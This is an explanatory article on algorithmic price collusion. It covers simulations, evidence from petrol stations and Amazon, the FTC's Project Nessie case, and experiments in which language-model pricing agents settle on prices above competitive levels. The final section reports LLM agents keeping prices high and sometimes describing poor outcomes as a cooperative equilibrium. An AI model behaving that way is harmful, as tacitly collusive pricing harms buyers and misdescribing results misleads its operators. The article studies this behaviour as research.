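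| 3 | High | $10 | $12.50 | $12.00 |
| 4 | High | $10 | $11.25 | $12.00 |
| 5 | Low | $6 | $11.25 | $9.00 |
| 6 | High | $10 | $10.63 | $9.00 |

From round 6 both programs charge the high price forever, because their estimates for it never drop below $10. Neither program records the $18 that it would earn by undercutting alone, since both tried the low price only in the same rounds. If one program cut its price at random even once, it would earn $18, the other's estimate for the high price would fall to about $6, and both would soon settle on the low price.

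Computer scientists call this use of inflated starting estimates optimistic initialization. Each result that falls short of its estimate leads the program to try something else, so it explores without choosing at random. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) compared this method with random exploration in a market where identical products cost 1 to make and customers pay up to 2. Programs without memory ended up pricing well above cost when they started with inflated estimates. With random exploration, they almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. The results differed in the same way when the programs had a memory but gave almost no weight to future profits. Calvano and colleagues call the high prices in these cases spurious collusion.

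The learning rule also affects prices. The bakeries' programs learn only from the price they charged, which *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) calls asynchronous learning. A synchronous program also calculates what its other prices would have earned. After round 1 it would calculate that the low price would have brought in $18, and both bakeries would end up pricing low. In the paper's simple simulated market, synchronous learning could lead to competitive prices and asynchronous learning to prices close to the monopoly level. But a synchronous program needs information about demand that a real seller may not have.

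*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) also presents evidence that too little exploration can produce seemingly collusive profits, and suggests that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder. If so, some of the high prices in simulations would disappear as firms improved their software.

Researchers dispute how much of the original 2020 experiment this explains. Calvano and colleagues point out that their 2020 programs explored at random. *Less than meets the eye*, the abstract of a 2024 talk, attributes both the high prices and the apparent punishments to simultaneous experiments and slow learning, not to each other. Den Boer and colleagues' two-price market produced both kinds of result in a single experiment.

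### Trial prices that move together

A seller can experiment with prices without tracking its rivals at all. It tries a price, records the profit and returns to the prices that did well. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied two sellers who both do this, each as if it were the only one in the market. With their numbers converted to dollars, a seller that charges p while its rival charges r serves

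customers = 480 − 9p + 6r

The product costs nothing to make. The competitive price is $40, and a single owner of both shops would charge $80.

If the rival's trial prices vary independently around $40, the last term averages 240, and the seller's data look like 720 − 9p. The most profitable price on that curve is $40, so ignoring the rival does no harm. But if both sellers always try the same price at the same time, the data look like 480 − 3p. A $1 increase seems to lose three customers instead of nine, because the rival's simultaneous increase brings in six. The most profitable price on this curve is $80. Both sellers would therefore choose the monopoly price without seeing what the other charges.

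The trials can coincide because many learning algorithms involve little or no randomness. Hansen and colleagues used one called UCB, for upper confidence bound, which in its basic form gives each price a score and charges the price with the highest:

score = average profit at this price + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of the round and n is how often the program has charged that price, so the second term raises the scores of rarely used prices and leads the program to try them again. Suppose the bakeries use this rule and demand never varies. Each tries both prices once in the first two rounds. Even if they try them in opposite order, both have then earned $2 from the high price and $18 from the low one. Their scores are identical, so they charge the same price in round 3 and in every later round. In those rounds, the high price earns each of them $10 and the low price $6. Hansen and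 colleagues prove that the share of rounds at the low price shrinks towards zero.

Random changes in demand, or noise, can break this pattern. In simulations with 91 possible prices and two million rounds, the median final price was equivalent to $75 when the noise was smallest and $47 when it was largest. When both sellers instead used a method that picks a random price in 1% of rounds, the price was about $41 or $42 at every noise level.

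*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* similarly finds that prices stayed high in its experiments only in special cases where all the sellers ran the same version of certain algorithms, including UCB. However, *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that prices can be high even when sellers experiment independently. Its sellers repeatedly estimate demand from past data and then set the price that looks best, and this process can make their prices correlated.

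### A fast seller and a slow one

Economists usually model competing sellers as setting prices at the same time. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, let one seller reprice more often than the other and show that this alone can raise both sellers' prices.

Suppose that in the $40 market above, one seller changes its price once a week, and the other's program responds almost immediately with whatever price earns it the most. That price is $26.67 plus a third of the slow seller's price. If the slow seller raises its price by $3, the fast one raises its own by $1. The slow seller would normally lose 27 customers after such an increase, but the fast seller's increase brings 6 of them back. Because it loses fewer customers by raising its price, the slow seller raises it to $45.71.

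| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reprice weekly | $40.00 | $40.00 | $14,400 | $14,400 |
| One weekly, one daily | $44.80 | $41.60 | $14,623 | $15,575 |
| One weekly, one almost instantly | $45.71 | $41.90 | $14,629 | $15,804 |
| Single owner | $80.00 | $80.00 | $19,200 | $19,200 |

The fast program never punishes anyone, since it always charges the price that earns it the most at that moment. The slow seller also earns more than it would under ordinary competition. It would gain nothing by buying equally fast software if both sellers then went back to setting prices simultaneously at $40.

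Prices can rise further if the two sellers' programs respond to each other. Brown and MacKay show that simple linear rules based on a rival's price can then support prices as high as the fully collusive level. They also fitted a model of unequal pricing speeds to data on five online retailers, and estimated that average prices were 5% higher than they would be under simultaneous pricing.

In a later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay study a fast seller that commits to a pricing rule for several periods at a time. It chooses a rule that makes a high price the rival's most profitable response, even if the rival cares only about immediate profit. The rule is close to a threat, but only the fast seller makes one. That seller can earn more than it would under full collusion.

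### Random prices against a learning program

Calvano and colleagues argued in 2020 that high prices not sustained by rewards and punishments result from a failure to optimise. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. Two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, and a buyer willing to pay up to $1 buys from the cheaper seller. The competitive price is close to zero.

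One seller uses a no-regret algorithm. In the long run, such an algorithm earns about as much per round as the best single price would have earned against the prices its rival charged. The other seller draws each price at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of what happens in the market.

If the second seller draws its price uniformly between zero and $1, the learner makes a sale at price p with probability 1 − p. It earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at 50 cents, so the learner settles there and earns an average of 25 cents a round. The random seller undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 25 cents, and so earns an average of 12.5 cents a round. The buyer pays 37.5 cents on average. The random prices can't serve as a threat, because they don't depend on what the learner does.

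Other distributions do better. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated the best one numerically and found that each seller earned about 37 cents, with an average price of about 74 cents. They also proved that this outcome can be stable if the learner meets the stricter standard of no swap regret, which means it could not have gained noticeably by replacing every use of any one price with some other price. Neither seller can then gain significantly by switching algorithms, so both are optimising. But when both sellers used common no-regret methods, prices fell to the competitive level.

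Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepts the result but disputes that it is collusion. Collusion requires both sellers to be complicit, he argues, and here only the random seller is not competing normally. When the learner charges 50 cents, the random seller could earn almost 50 cents in that round by charging slightly less, but the learner would soon cut its own price in response. A seller that understands this may deliberately give up the immediate gain to keep prices high. Hartline concedes that a regulator may struggle to tell such a seller from one that prices carelessly, with no intention of keeping prices high.

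### Telling the causes apart

An investigator with access to the programs could run three tests. The first is the forced price cut described earlier. The second is to retrain one program from scratch, with plenty of random exploration, against the other program's fixed strategy. The third is to replace one seller's program with one that always charges the most profitable price given its rival's recent prices. The table shows what each test should find if the cause is as described.

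| Why prices are high | Forced price cut | One program retrained | One seller replaced by a best-responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected punishment | The rival cuts too, and the cut loses money | It learns to price high | Prices fall |
| Failed learning | The cut pays, with no retaliation | It learns to undercut | Prices fall |
| Correlated trials | The cut pays at first, because the rival does not see it | It learns to undercut | Prices fall |
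| Fast seller facing a slow one | The fast seller follows the slow one down | The slow seller learns to price high again | Prices stay high if it replaces the fast seller |
| Random prices against a learner | The random seller does not react | The learner returns to its old price | Prices stay high if it replaces the learner |

In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment by forcing price cuts. They found it in the sessions with random exploration and patient programs, but not in the cases they call spurious. The test can mislead when one seller is faster. If the slow seller in the dollar example cuts its price from $45.71 to $40, the fast one drops from $41.90 to $40 and the slow seller's profit falls, which looks like retaliation. But $41.90 was already the fast seller's most profitable response before the cut, whereas a colluding seller would have been passing up a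 chance to undercut.

Retraining is closer to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit, which found almost no pair of programs with threats strong enough to deter both sellers.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes an audit that uses a stricter version of regret to measure the profit a seller passes up. The audit would flag the random seller but not the learner, which identifies whose conduct is keeping prices up. Price records alone rarely show this. Calvano and colleagues note that studies of real markets have typically been unable to identify the mechanism behind high prices.

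### Whether the cause matters

A buyer who pays $80 instead of $40 loses $40, whatever caused the higher price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without threats. Hartline would keep the narrower definition but regulate both manipulative and careless sellers. The two positions may be similar in practice, since both would have regulators look beyond agreements and threats.

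The stronger reason to separate the causes is that a remedy for one may do nothing about another. A ban on threats would not affect the fast seller, which makes none, but making both sellers reprice at the same times would bring their prices back to $40. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and a co-author, 2022) makes the legal version of this argument, that a single firm with a superior algorithm can start the harm without any coordination.

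Failed learning might correct itself, because a bakery that fixed its program could earn $18 instead of $10 until the other responded. A regulator could also intervene in the learning process, which Abada and Lambin (2020) found could make the market more competitive in their simulations of battery operators. But Hansen and colleagues warn that sellers may have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified", because they earn more together when they all ignore one another.

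Den Boer and colleagues see little reason yet for competition agencies to be suspicious of pricing algorithms, unless the software carries out a cartel agreement or somebody wrote it with collusive intent. That is reasonable advice about programs that learn to collude on their own, but it leaves out Brown and MacKay's fast seller, which can cause high prices without a cartel agreement or collusive intent.

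### Better forecasts can make collusion harder

Better software does not always help sellers keep prices high. In *Collusion by Algorithm* (2019), Miklós-Thal and Tucker model firms whose algorithms predict demand. With good forecasts, colluding firms can fit their prices to demand, but each firm can also see when undercutting the others would be most profitable.

In the bakery example, an undercut gains $8 in the first week and costs $4 in every later week. With a discount factor of 0.7, the later losses are worth 4 × 0.7/0.3, or $9.33 today, which is enough to deter it. Now suppose demand is 50% above average in half of all weeks and 50% below in the others. If the bakeries cannot predict which kind of week is coming, the expected gain is still $8 and prices stay high. If they can, undercutting in a strong week gains $12 while the expected future losses are still $9.33, so the high price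 no longer holds in those weeks. To keep colluding, the bakeries would have to charge less in strong weeks, when most customers are buying.

Miklós-Thal and Tucker conclude that better forecasting can lower prices and leave consumers better off. In *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2024), they add that fears about collusion may be overblown given the algorithms that firms commonly use. Better forecasts can also support collusion and raise prices, by helping a seller tell whether it lost sales to weak demand or to a rival's secret price cut. Forecasts might raise prices even among sellers who ignore one another. In simulations by Hansen and colleagues, prices were highest when demand was least noisy, and a program that predicts demand well removes some of the noise from its own experiments.

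## Evidence from petrol stations and online shops

Economists studying a real market usually see only prices, whereas in a simulation they know both sellers' code and can rerun the market. From the prices they must infer which sellers use a pricing program, what it does, and what prices would have been without it. They have done parts of this for German petrol stations and American online shops. A lawsuit over Amazon's own prices may reveal more, because it gives the government access to the company's internal documents.

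### German petrol stations

Germany publishes petrol stations' prices, so anyone can track them, and rivals can do so with software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study what happened to stations' margins after pricing software became widely available in 2017. The four economists had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from each station's pricing. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a shorter article with the same title.

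The economists looked for four signs that a station had adopted a new program. The station might change its price more times a day, respond faster to a rival's price change, or react differently to the price of crude oil or to local weather. For each sign, they picked the week when the station's behavior changed most clearly. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of the four weeks fell within a four-week period. About 20% of stations met this test.

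Such coincidences can happen by chance. If the four weeks were scattered at random over three years, at least two would fall within four weeks of each other more than a quarter of the time. The dates are better evidence because most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software. Even so, some stations may have had no new program. A station without one might have started repricing more often only because the station across the road did.

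Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect their margins. For example, a manager who buys new software might have raised margins anyway. Economists deal with this by using an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but doesn't otherwise affect margins. Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. Headquarters may subsidise it, so a station is more likely to adopt when many others in its brand have, whatever its manager is like.

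The instrument fails if the brand makes another change that affects margins at the same time as it adopts the software. If headquarters also launched a loyalty card, for example, the estimated effect of the software would include the card's effect. Stations without a local competitor provide a partial check, since a card that raised margins generally should have raised theirs too.

In the published study, adoption raised margins only at stations that had a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put the average increase at about 15%. Where every station in a small market adopted, margins were almost 40% higher than in markets where none did. For a station that keeps 8 cents a litre after tax and the cost of fuel, these increases equal 1.2 cents and about 3 cents a litre.

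Earlier drafts gave smaller figures than the published paper. The working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) reported an increase of 9% overall and 28% in duopolies where both stations adopted, with no change where only one did. In a July 2020 draft, the increases were 12% and nearly 30%. The published small-market figure also covers markets with three stations, so it is not directly comparable with the duopoly figures. The pattern is more trustworthy than any of the percentages because it stayed the same across the versions.

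### What the German margins can and cannot show

The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations forecast demand or charge more at busy hours, stations with no competitor should have gained too, but they didn't. Brown and MacKay's fast seller doesn't explain the pattern either, because margins didn't rise when only one station in a German duopoly adopted the software.

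Clark and Ershov also report that in markets where every station adopted pricing algorithms, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to respond to an increase. They compare this to a punishment strategy or to price matching. However, stations also match price cuts in ordinary competition, to avoid losing customers. As the audits of simulated programs showed, one cut following another does not establish that the threat of retaliation keeps prices high.

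The stations' programs also may not have been independent. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from a single developer, a2i Systems. Two stations with the same program might run their price trials in step, as in Hansen and colleagues' simulations, or the supplier might use one client's data to advise the other. Assad and colleagues could not see which software a station used. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software stations use. They add that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software firms.

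The 2020 working paper also reported that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing. Assad and colleagues took this as a sign that the programs had gradually learned to collude tacitly. A better demand forecast should raise margins as soon as a station starts using it, whereas learning how a rival responds takes time.

The delay has other possible explanations. Managers may have kept the software within narrow limits at first and relaxed them as they came to trust it, which would mean that people did the learning. Suppliers may have changed the software. The estimated adoption dates could be too early, for instance if a station tested the software for months before relying on it. Local costs or demand may also have changed during that year.

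Calvano and colleagues' simulated programs would have needed decades to learn to collude in a real shop. Commercial programs have a head start because they train on past data before they set any prices, but without their code or settings, nobody can say whether they could plausibly learn to collude within a year.

### Allergy medicine at five retailers

Brown and MacKay's estimate that unequal pricing speeds raised average prices by 5% is based on hourly price records from five large online retailers. The records cover seven brands of allergy medicine, including Claritin and Zyrtec. According to Brown and MacKay's online appendix, more than 1.5 million of the prices came from one retailer, labelled A.

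Hourly price records show how often a retailer reprices, even if the retailer doesn't disclose it. If its prices change only in the early hours of one day each week, it probably runs its pricing program weekly. Brown and MacKay found that each retailer repriced at its own regular interval. The retailers that repriced more often appeared to use rules based on rivals' prices, which Brown and MacKay inferred from how one retailer's prices moved after another's.

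Prices for identical products also differed widely. In one example from MacKay and his co-author, a pack of Allegra cost $17, $14 or $13 depending on the retailer. Their model predicts such gaps, but it may not explain all of them. The most expensive pack cost 31% more than the cheapest, while the gap in the earlier example of a slow and a fast seller was 9%. A slow retailer may also have higher costs, or customers who rarely compare prices.

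The 5% figure is further from the data than the repricing intervals are, because no record exists of the same market with simultaneous pricing.

### Repricers that push prices back up

Repricing software initially lowered prices on Amazon's marketplace. Musolff, in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, found that merchants cut their prices by 16.93% when they started using a repricing tool, and that market prices fell by 9.67%.

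Repricing companies then developed "resetting" strategies, of which the "yo-yo" setting described earlier is one kind. The program regularly raises its price to induce competitors to do the same. Suppose two programs take hourly turns undercutting each other by 25 cents, and neither goes below $8. Without resets, both stay at $8. Now suppose one of them raises its price to $12 every midnight. At 1 a.m. the rival's program follows its usual rule and moves to $11.75. At 2 a.m. the first goes to $11.50, and by 4 p.m. the price is back at $8. Over the day, the cheapest offer averages $9.25.

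The rival's program raises its price because its rule ties that price to whatever the other seller charges, so the increase doesn't depend on memory or threats. The seller that resets its price loses customers for an hour, and then both sellers benefit from the higher prices. But a third seller with a fixed price of $8.50 would prevent this by keeping the rival's program at $8.25.

This may be why the number of competitors matters. Musolff found that in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4% after one seller adopted a resetting strategy. A 9.67% fall followed by an 11.4% rise would return a price almost exactly to its starting level, but the two figures come from different sets of markets.

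Musolff's data show more about the software than the German or allergy-medicine records do, because they identify when a merchant starts using a repricing tool or a resetting strategy. His forecast that prices could rise substantially as more merchants adopt resetting is less certain. It comes from a model where merchants choose a repricing strategy instead of each individual price, and the model predicts that the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price. The model fits the data better than the standard theory of price cycles does, but the cycles were still rare, even though every product in the sample had at least one merchant with a repricing tool.

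The higher prices that resetting produces are only partly an emergent outcome. The company that designed the reset intended them, though the owner of the undercutting program did not ask for them.

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) suggests that coordination between sellers' programs on Amazon can also help shoppers. The study simulates sellers whose programs learn both what price to charge and how much to bid for advertising. When shoppers compare only a few products because searching takes too much effort, the programs learn to bid less against one another. Advertising then costs the sellers less, and prices can fall below the competitive level.

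Zhao and Berman report supporting evidence from a large set of Amazon data, but they too inferred the use of algorithms. According to Zhao's slides, they estimated it from how closely prices moved together. This measure is rough, since two sellers who buy from the same wholesaler may change their prices together without using algorithms.

### Project Nessie

Amazon also sells goods itself, in competition with other online shops. In September 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, and a group of states sued the company for illegally maintaining a monopoly. Part of the case concerns a pricing algorithm code-named Project Nessie.

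The *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises allegations that Amazon's usual policy was never to be the first to lower a price. When a shop it monitored changed a price, up or down, Amazon allegedly copied the change to the penny. The Nessie algorithm allegedly departed from this policy by raising prices first.

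According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon tested in the early 2010s whether other shops' programs followed its prices, and found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price". The complaint says that from 2014, Nessie predicted how likely the cheapest competing shops were to follow a price increase on a given product, and that Amazon raised the price where they were most likely to follow and kept it there once they did.

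The FTC says Amazon considered the risk worthwhile if other shops followed at least 20% of the time. This can make sense because Amazon can quickly reverse an increase that fails, while the gains from a successful one can last. Suppose a product costs Amazon $15 and sells to 100 customers a day at $20, for a daily profit of $500. Amazon raises the price to $22. If rivals follow, it keeps 90 customers and earns $630 a day. If they don't, it keeps only 50, earns $350 and returns to $20 the next day. With one success in five attempts, the four failures cost Amazon $600 in lost profit, which the success recovers within five days.

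According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon used Nessie to price more than 8 million purchased items in April 2018 alone, which together cost customers almost $194 million. The FTC cites Amazon's own calculation that Nessie generated over $1 billion in additional profit from 2016 to 2018, even though the higher prices reduced the number of items sold. The FTC says Amazon switched Nessie off during the Christmas season and Prime Day sales, when customers and the media were paying more attention, and paused it in 2019 because of regulatory scrutiny. It also says that in January 2022 an Amazon executive asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie" again.

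Amazon disputes the alleged purpose of Nessie. Its spokesman said that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that the company had scrapped it years earlier because it did not work as intended (Fortune, 2023). GeekWire's *FTC alleges Amazon tested price increases as part of secret Project Nessie* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which former employees described the problem. When the retailer Target held a sale, Amazon and other shops matched its prices, and they kept their prices low after the sale ended because they were still matching one another.

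That account is technically plausible. Programs that match each other exactly have a loop gain of 1, so they stay at whatever price they reach until a seller raises it. But the same step can also push an ordinary price higher. The FTC says Nessie raised prices on products that Amazon was already selling at a profit. The best evidence would be a record of each product's price before the rivals' sale, during it and after Nessie acted. The record would support Amazon's account if Nessie stopped at the old price, and the FTC's account if Nessie regularly went above it.

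The FTC alleges that rivals had only set their programs to match prices, and that Amazon exploited this without any agreement with them. If so, the high prices depended on programs responding to one another, but Amazon planned them. The FTC therefore calls Nessie an unfair method of competition and does not allege in that claim that the shops conspired.

In September 2024 the court refused to dismiss the FTC's claims, including the one about Nessie. At that stage a judge must treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the decision does not establish that they are. In March 2025 the court permanently dismissed New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's claims about Nessie, according to the legal news service Law360.

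Amazon asked the judge in October 2026 to drop the FTC's Nessie claim too (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). In late November, the FTC opposed Amazon's attempt to narrow the case (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*). A judge will hear the case without a jury. The trial is due to start in late March 2027, and the judge has refused to delay it (Koenig, 2026, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*).

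The trial may reveal how Nessie set prices, but perhaps not everything Amazon's managers said about it. In February 2026 the FTC accused Amazon executives of hiding evidence in the wider case by using self-deleting Signal messages, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. Amazon denies hiding evidence.

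## Language models as pricing agents

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error before they settled on high prices. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can set prices immediately because its developer has already trained it on an enormous amount of text, including textbook accounts of competition and cartels. A seller writes an instruction, called a prompt, in ordinary words, and the model returns a price. A model that acts on someone's behalf in this way is called a language-model agent.

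A Q-learning program's goal is a formula, but a language model is given its goal in words. An instruction to maximise profit does not specify how, and the model may fill the gap with ideas from its training text, such as the common business advice to avoid price wars. Small changes in the wording of the instruction could therefore change prices.

### Two GPT-4 sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents into the simulated market used by Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.93. The main runs, in December 2023 and January 2024, used GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but most later experiments copy the design.

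Fish and colleagues tested five models, each as the only seller in a market, and chose GPT-4. It found the best price in all three of its runs, and the other models never found it.

In the main experiment, each run lasts 300 rounds, or about three days at 15 minutes a round. Every round, each agent receives its goal, its cost per unit, a price above which no customer would buy, and a table of the last 100 rounds with both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. It is not told the demand formula or that its rival is a program, and the two sellers can communicate only through their prices. The model keeps no memory between rounds, so it writes down its plans and insights, which become part of the next prompt. When Fish and colleagues erased these notes in the single-seller market, GPT-4 found the best price in 6 of 12 runs instead of all 12.

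Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both instruct the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore different strategies. The first, called the profit prompt here, adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting prompt, allows risky or aggressive experiments and includes the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentions cooperation or retaliation.

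Each prompt was used in 21 runs, and both led to prices above the competitive level over the last 50 rounds. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was $1.69 and the profit gain was about 55%, on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. The profit prompt produced significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to a monopolist's. Pricing slightly above the monopoly level lowers profits only slightly, since two sellers charging $2.00 each earn only about 1% less than they would at $1.93.

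The reminder about lower prices gave the agents no new information. Agents with the profit prompt answered yes in all 20 trials when Fish and colleagues asked whether a lower price would typically sell more. The wording seems to have changed which considerations the agents acted on. Prompt wording had a similar effect in auctions. Bidders told that lower bids mean higher profits averaged a profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more often averaged 0.6%.

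### Fear of a price war

The agents' plans contain some clues about why prices stayed high. Of their 88,419 sentences, 239 mention a price war, and 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But a model's written reasons may not be what produced its price, so Fish and colleagues directly tested the connection between the two.

Researchers rewound each of the 42 runs to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its insights and asked it for a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the average price rose by 3.9 cents, about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 3.8 cents. Since the insights were blank in both cases, the sentences must have caused the difference. The sentences about avoiding a price war raised prices by 5.8 cents in runs with the undercutting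 prompt but by only 2 cents in runs with the profit prompt, perhaps because those agents were already avoiding price wars.

The test measured only the next price, and the effect was small. The result shows that concern about price wars contributes to high prices, but not that this concern explains most of the difference.

A price cut might not actually have led the rival to start a price war. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price followed its rival's, and consider the pattern consistent with reward and punishment. With the profit prompt, a ten-cent cut by one seller was associated with a cut of about one cent by the other in the next round. If the undercutter kept its price down, the estimates imply that the rival's price would eventually fall by about two cents. If both sellers started at $1.80, the undercutter would then earn about 6% more than before, so the rival's response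 would be too weak to deter it.

These estimates average over ordinary price movements, and a large, deliberate cut might have drawn a stronger response. Still, they raise the possibility that the agents were avoiding a price war that neither would have started. Prices would then have stayed high because of a belief the models already held, rather than one they learned from retaliation in the market.

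### The same prompts on newer models

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the profit prompt and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was $1.79 and the profit gain about 43%. Prices were still high after two years of progress in the models, although the GPT-5.2 sellers profited less from them than the GPT-4 sellers had.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, and 76% of its runs ended above the competitive price. Only 29% of runs with the undercutting prompt did, and their average price was below the competitive price. The earlier finding that both prompts lead to high prices therefore did not carry over to this model.

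In 2025 Fish and colleagues added to the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price barely changed, from $1.689 to $1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans. A larger drop might have been expected, since the threat of a price war matters less to an impatient seller.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, where the prompts set the agents' patience with a numerical discount factor. They used an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and ran each version of the market ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at $1.80, after 195 rounds on average. With a discount factor of zero, which makes all future profit worthless, two agents settled at the competitive price of $1.47. The two experiments used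 different models, but their instructions also differed greatly in strength. Agents with a mild preference for early profit still have plenty of reason to avoid a price war, and a discount factor of zero removes that reason.

### Adding sellers and making them different

Keppo and colleagues then changed one agent at a time. When a patient agent faced one with a discount factor of zero, the average price fell from $1.80 to $1.62. When one of two patient agents could not see its rival's past prices, the average was $1.58. A language model paired with a Q-learning program never settled, and prices ended at $1.51 if the Q-learning program had stopped learning and $1.58 if it was still learning. But pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version left the price almost unchanged at $1.78.

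They conclude that collusion between such agents is fragile, but their own check on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini makes this less reassuring. The same differences in patience and information lowered prices there too, but only from $2.31 to $2.00 and $2.09, still above the monopoly price. At $2.31, though, so many customers buy nothing that each seller earns only about 7% more than under competition, and a monopolist would charge less.

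Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as sellers are added and does not emerge with five. However, they compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, and the monopoly price rises because each new product gives customers another reason to buy. The table compares their average prices with benchmarks calculated from the same demand formula for each number of sellers.

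| Sellers | Competitive price | Price reached | Monopoly price | Price reached, relative to competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.80 | $1.93 | 22% higher |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 46% higher |
| 4 | $1.33 | $1.63 | $2.05 | 23% higher |
| 5 | $1.31 | $1.51 | $2.10 | 15% higher |

On this comparison, three sellers reached the full monopoly price. Five did not settle on a common price within 1,000 rounds, but even the cheapest charged 15% more than the competitive price at the end (3% more by Keppo and colleagues' benchmark). Adding sellers made coordination harder and slower, with four taking 542 rounds on average to settle, but it did not bring prices down to the competitive level.

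### Who leads and who profits

Competing shops may well give their agents similar goals and information but buy the models from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with four sellers and the cheapest current models from four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. All the models had the same prompt, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05.

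| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
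| One of each | $1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition because most of their prices drifted far above the monopoly level. Their plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to keep prices close to those of the other sellers, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. These sellers all used one small model with little reasoning, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the other experiments, so the result does not apply to OpenAI's models in general.

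The opening price had a lasting effect. Gemini opened at $3.00 in every run and Claude at $2.50. Prices usually fell during the first 30 rounds and then hardly moved, so markets that started higher tended to end higher. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at the $3.00 opening price. Each seller in those four runs earned less than half of what it would have under competition, yet the agents wrote that they had reached a stable cooperative equilibrium.

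Gemini led prices upwards but profited less than the models that followed it. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79. The lower price gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 87%, against 59% for Gemini. After round 30, Gemini lowered its price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, so DeepSeek could stay just below it. Fish and colleagues saw something similar when they gave one GPT-4 seller the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt. The seller with the profit prompt charged more but earned less.

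High prices that persist without retaliation don't fit the definition of tacit collusion well. The agents in Lee's markets stopped adjusting their prices, which looks more like the behavior of the programs that stop experimenting too soon.

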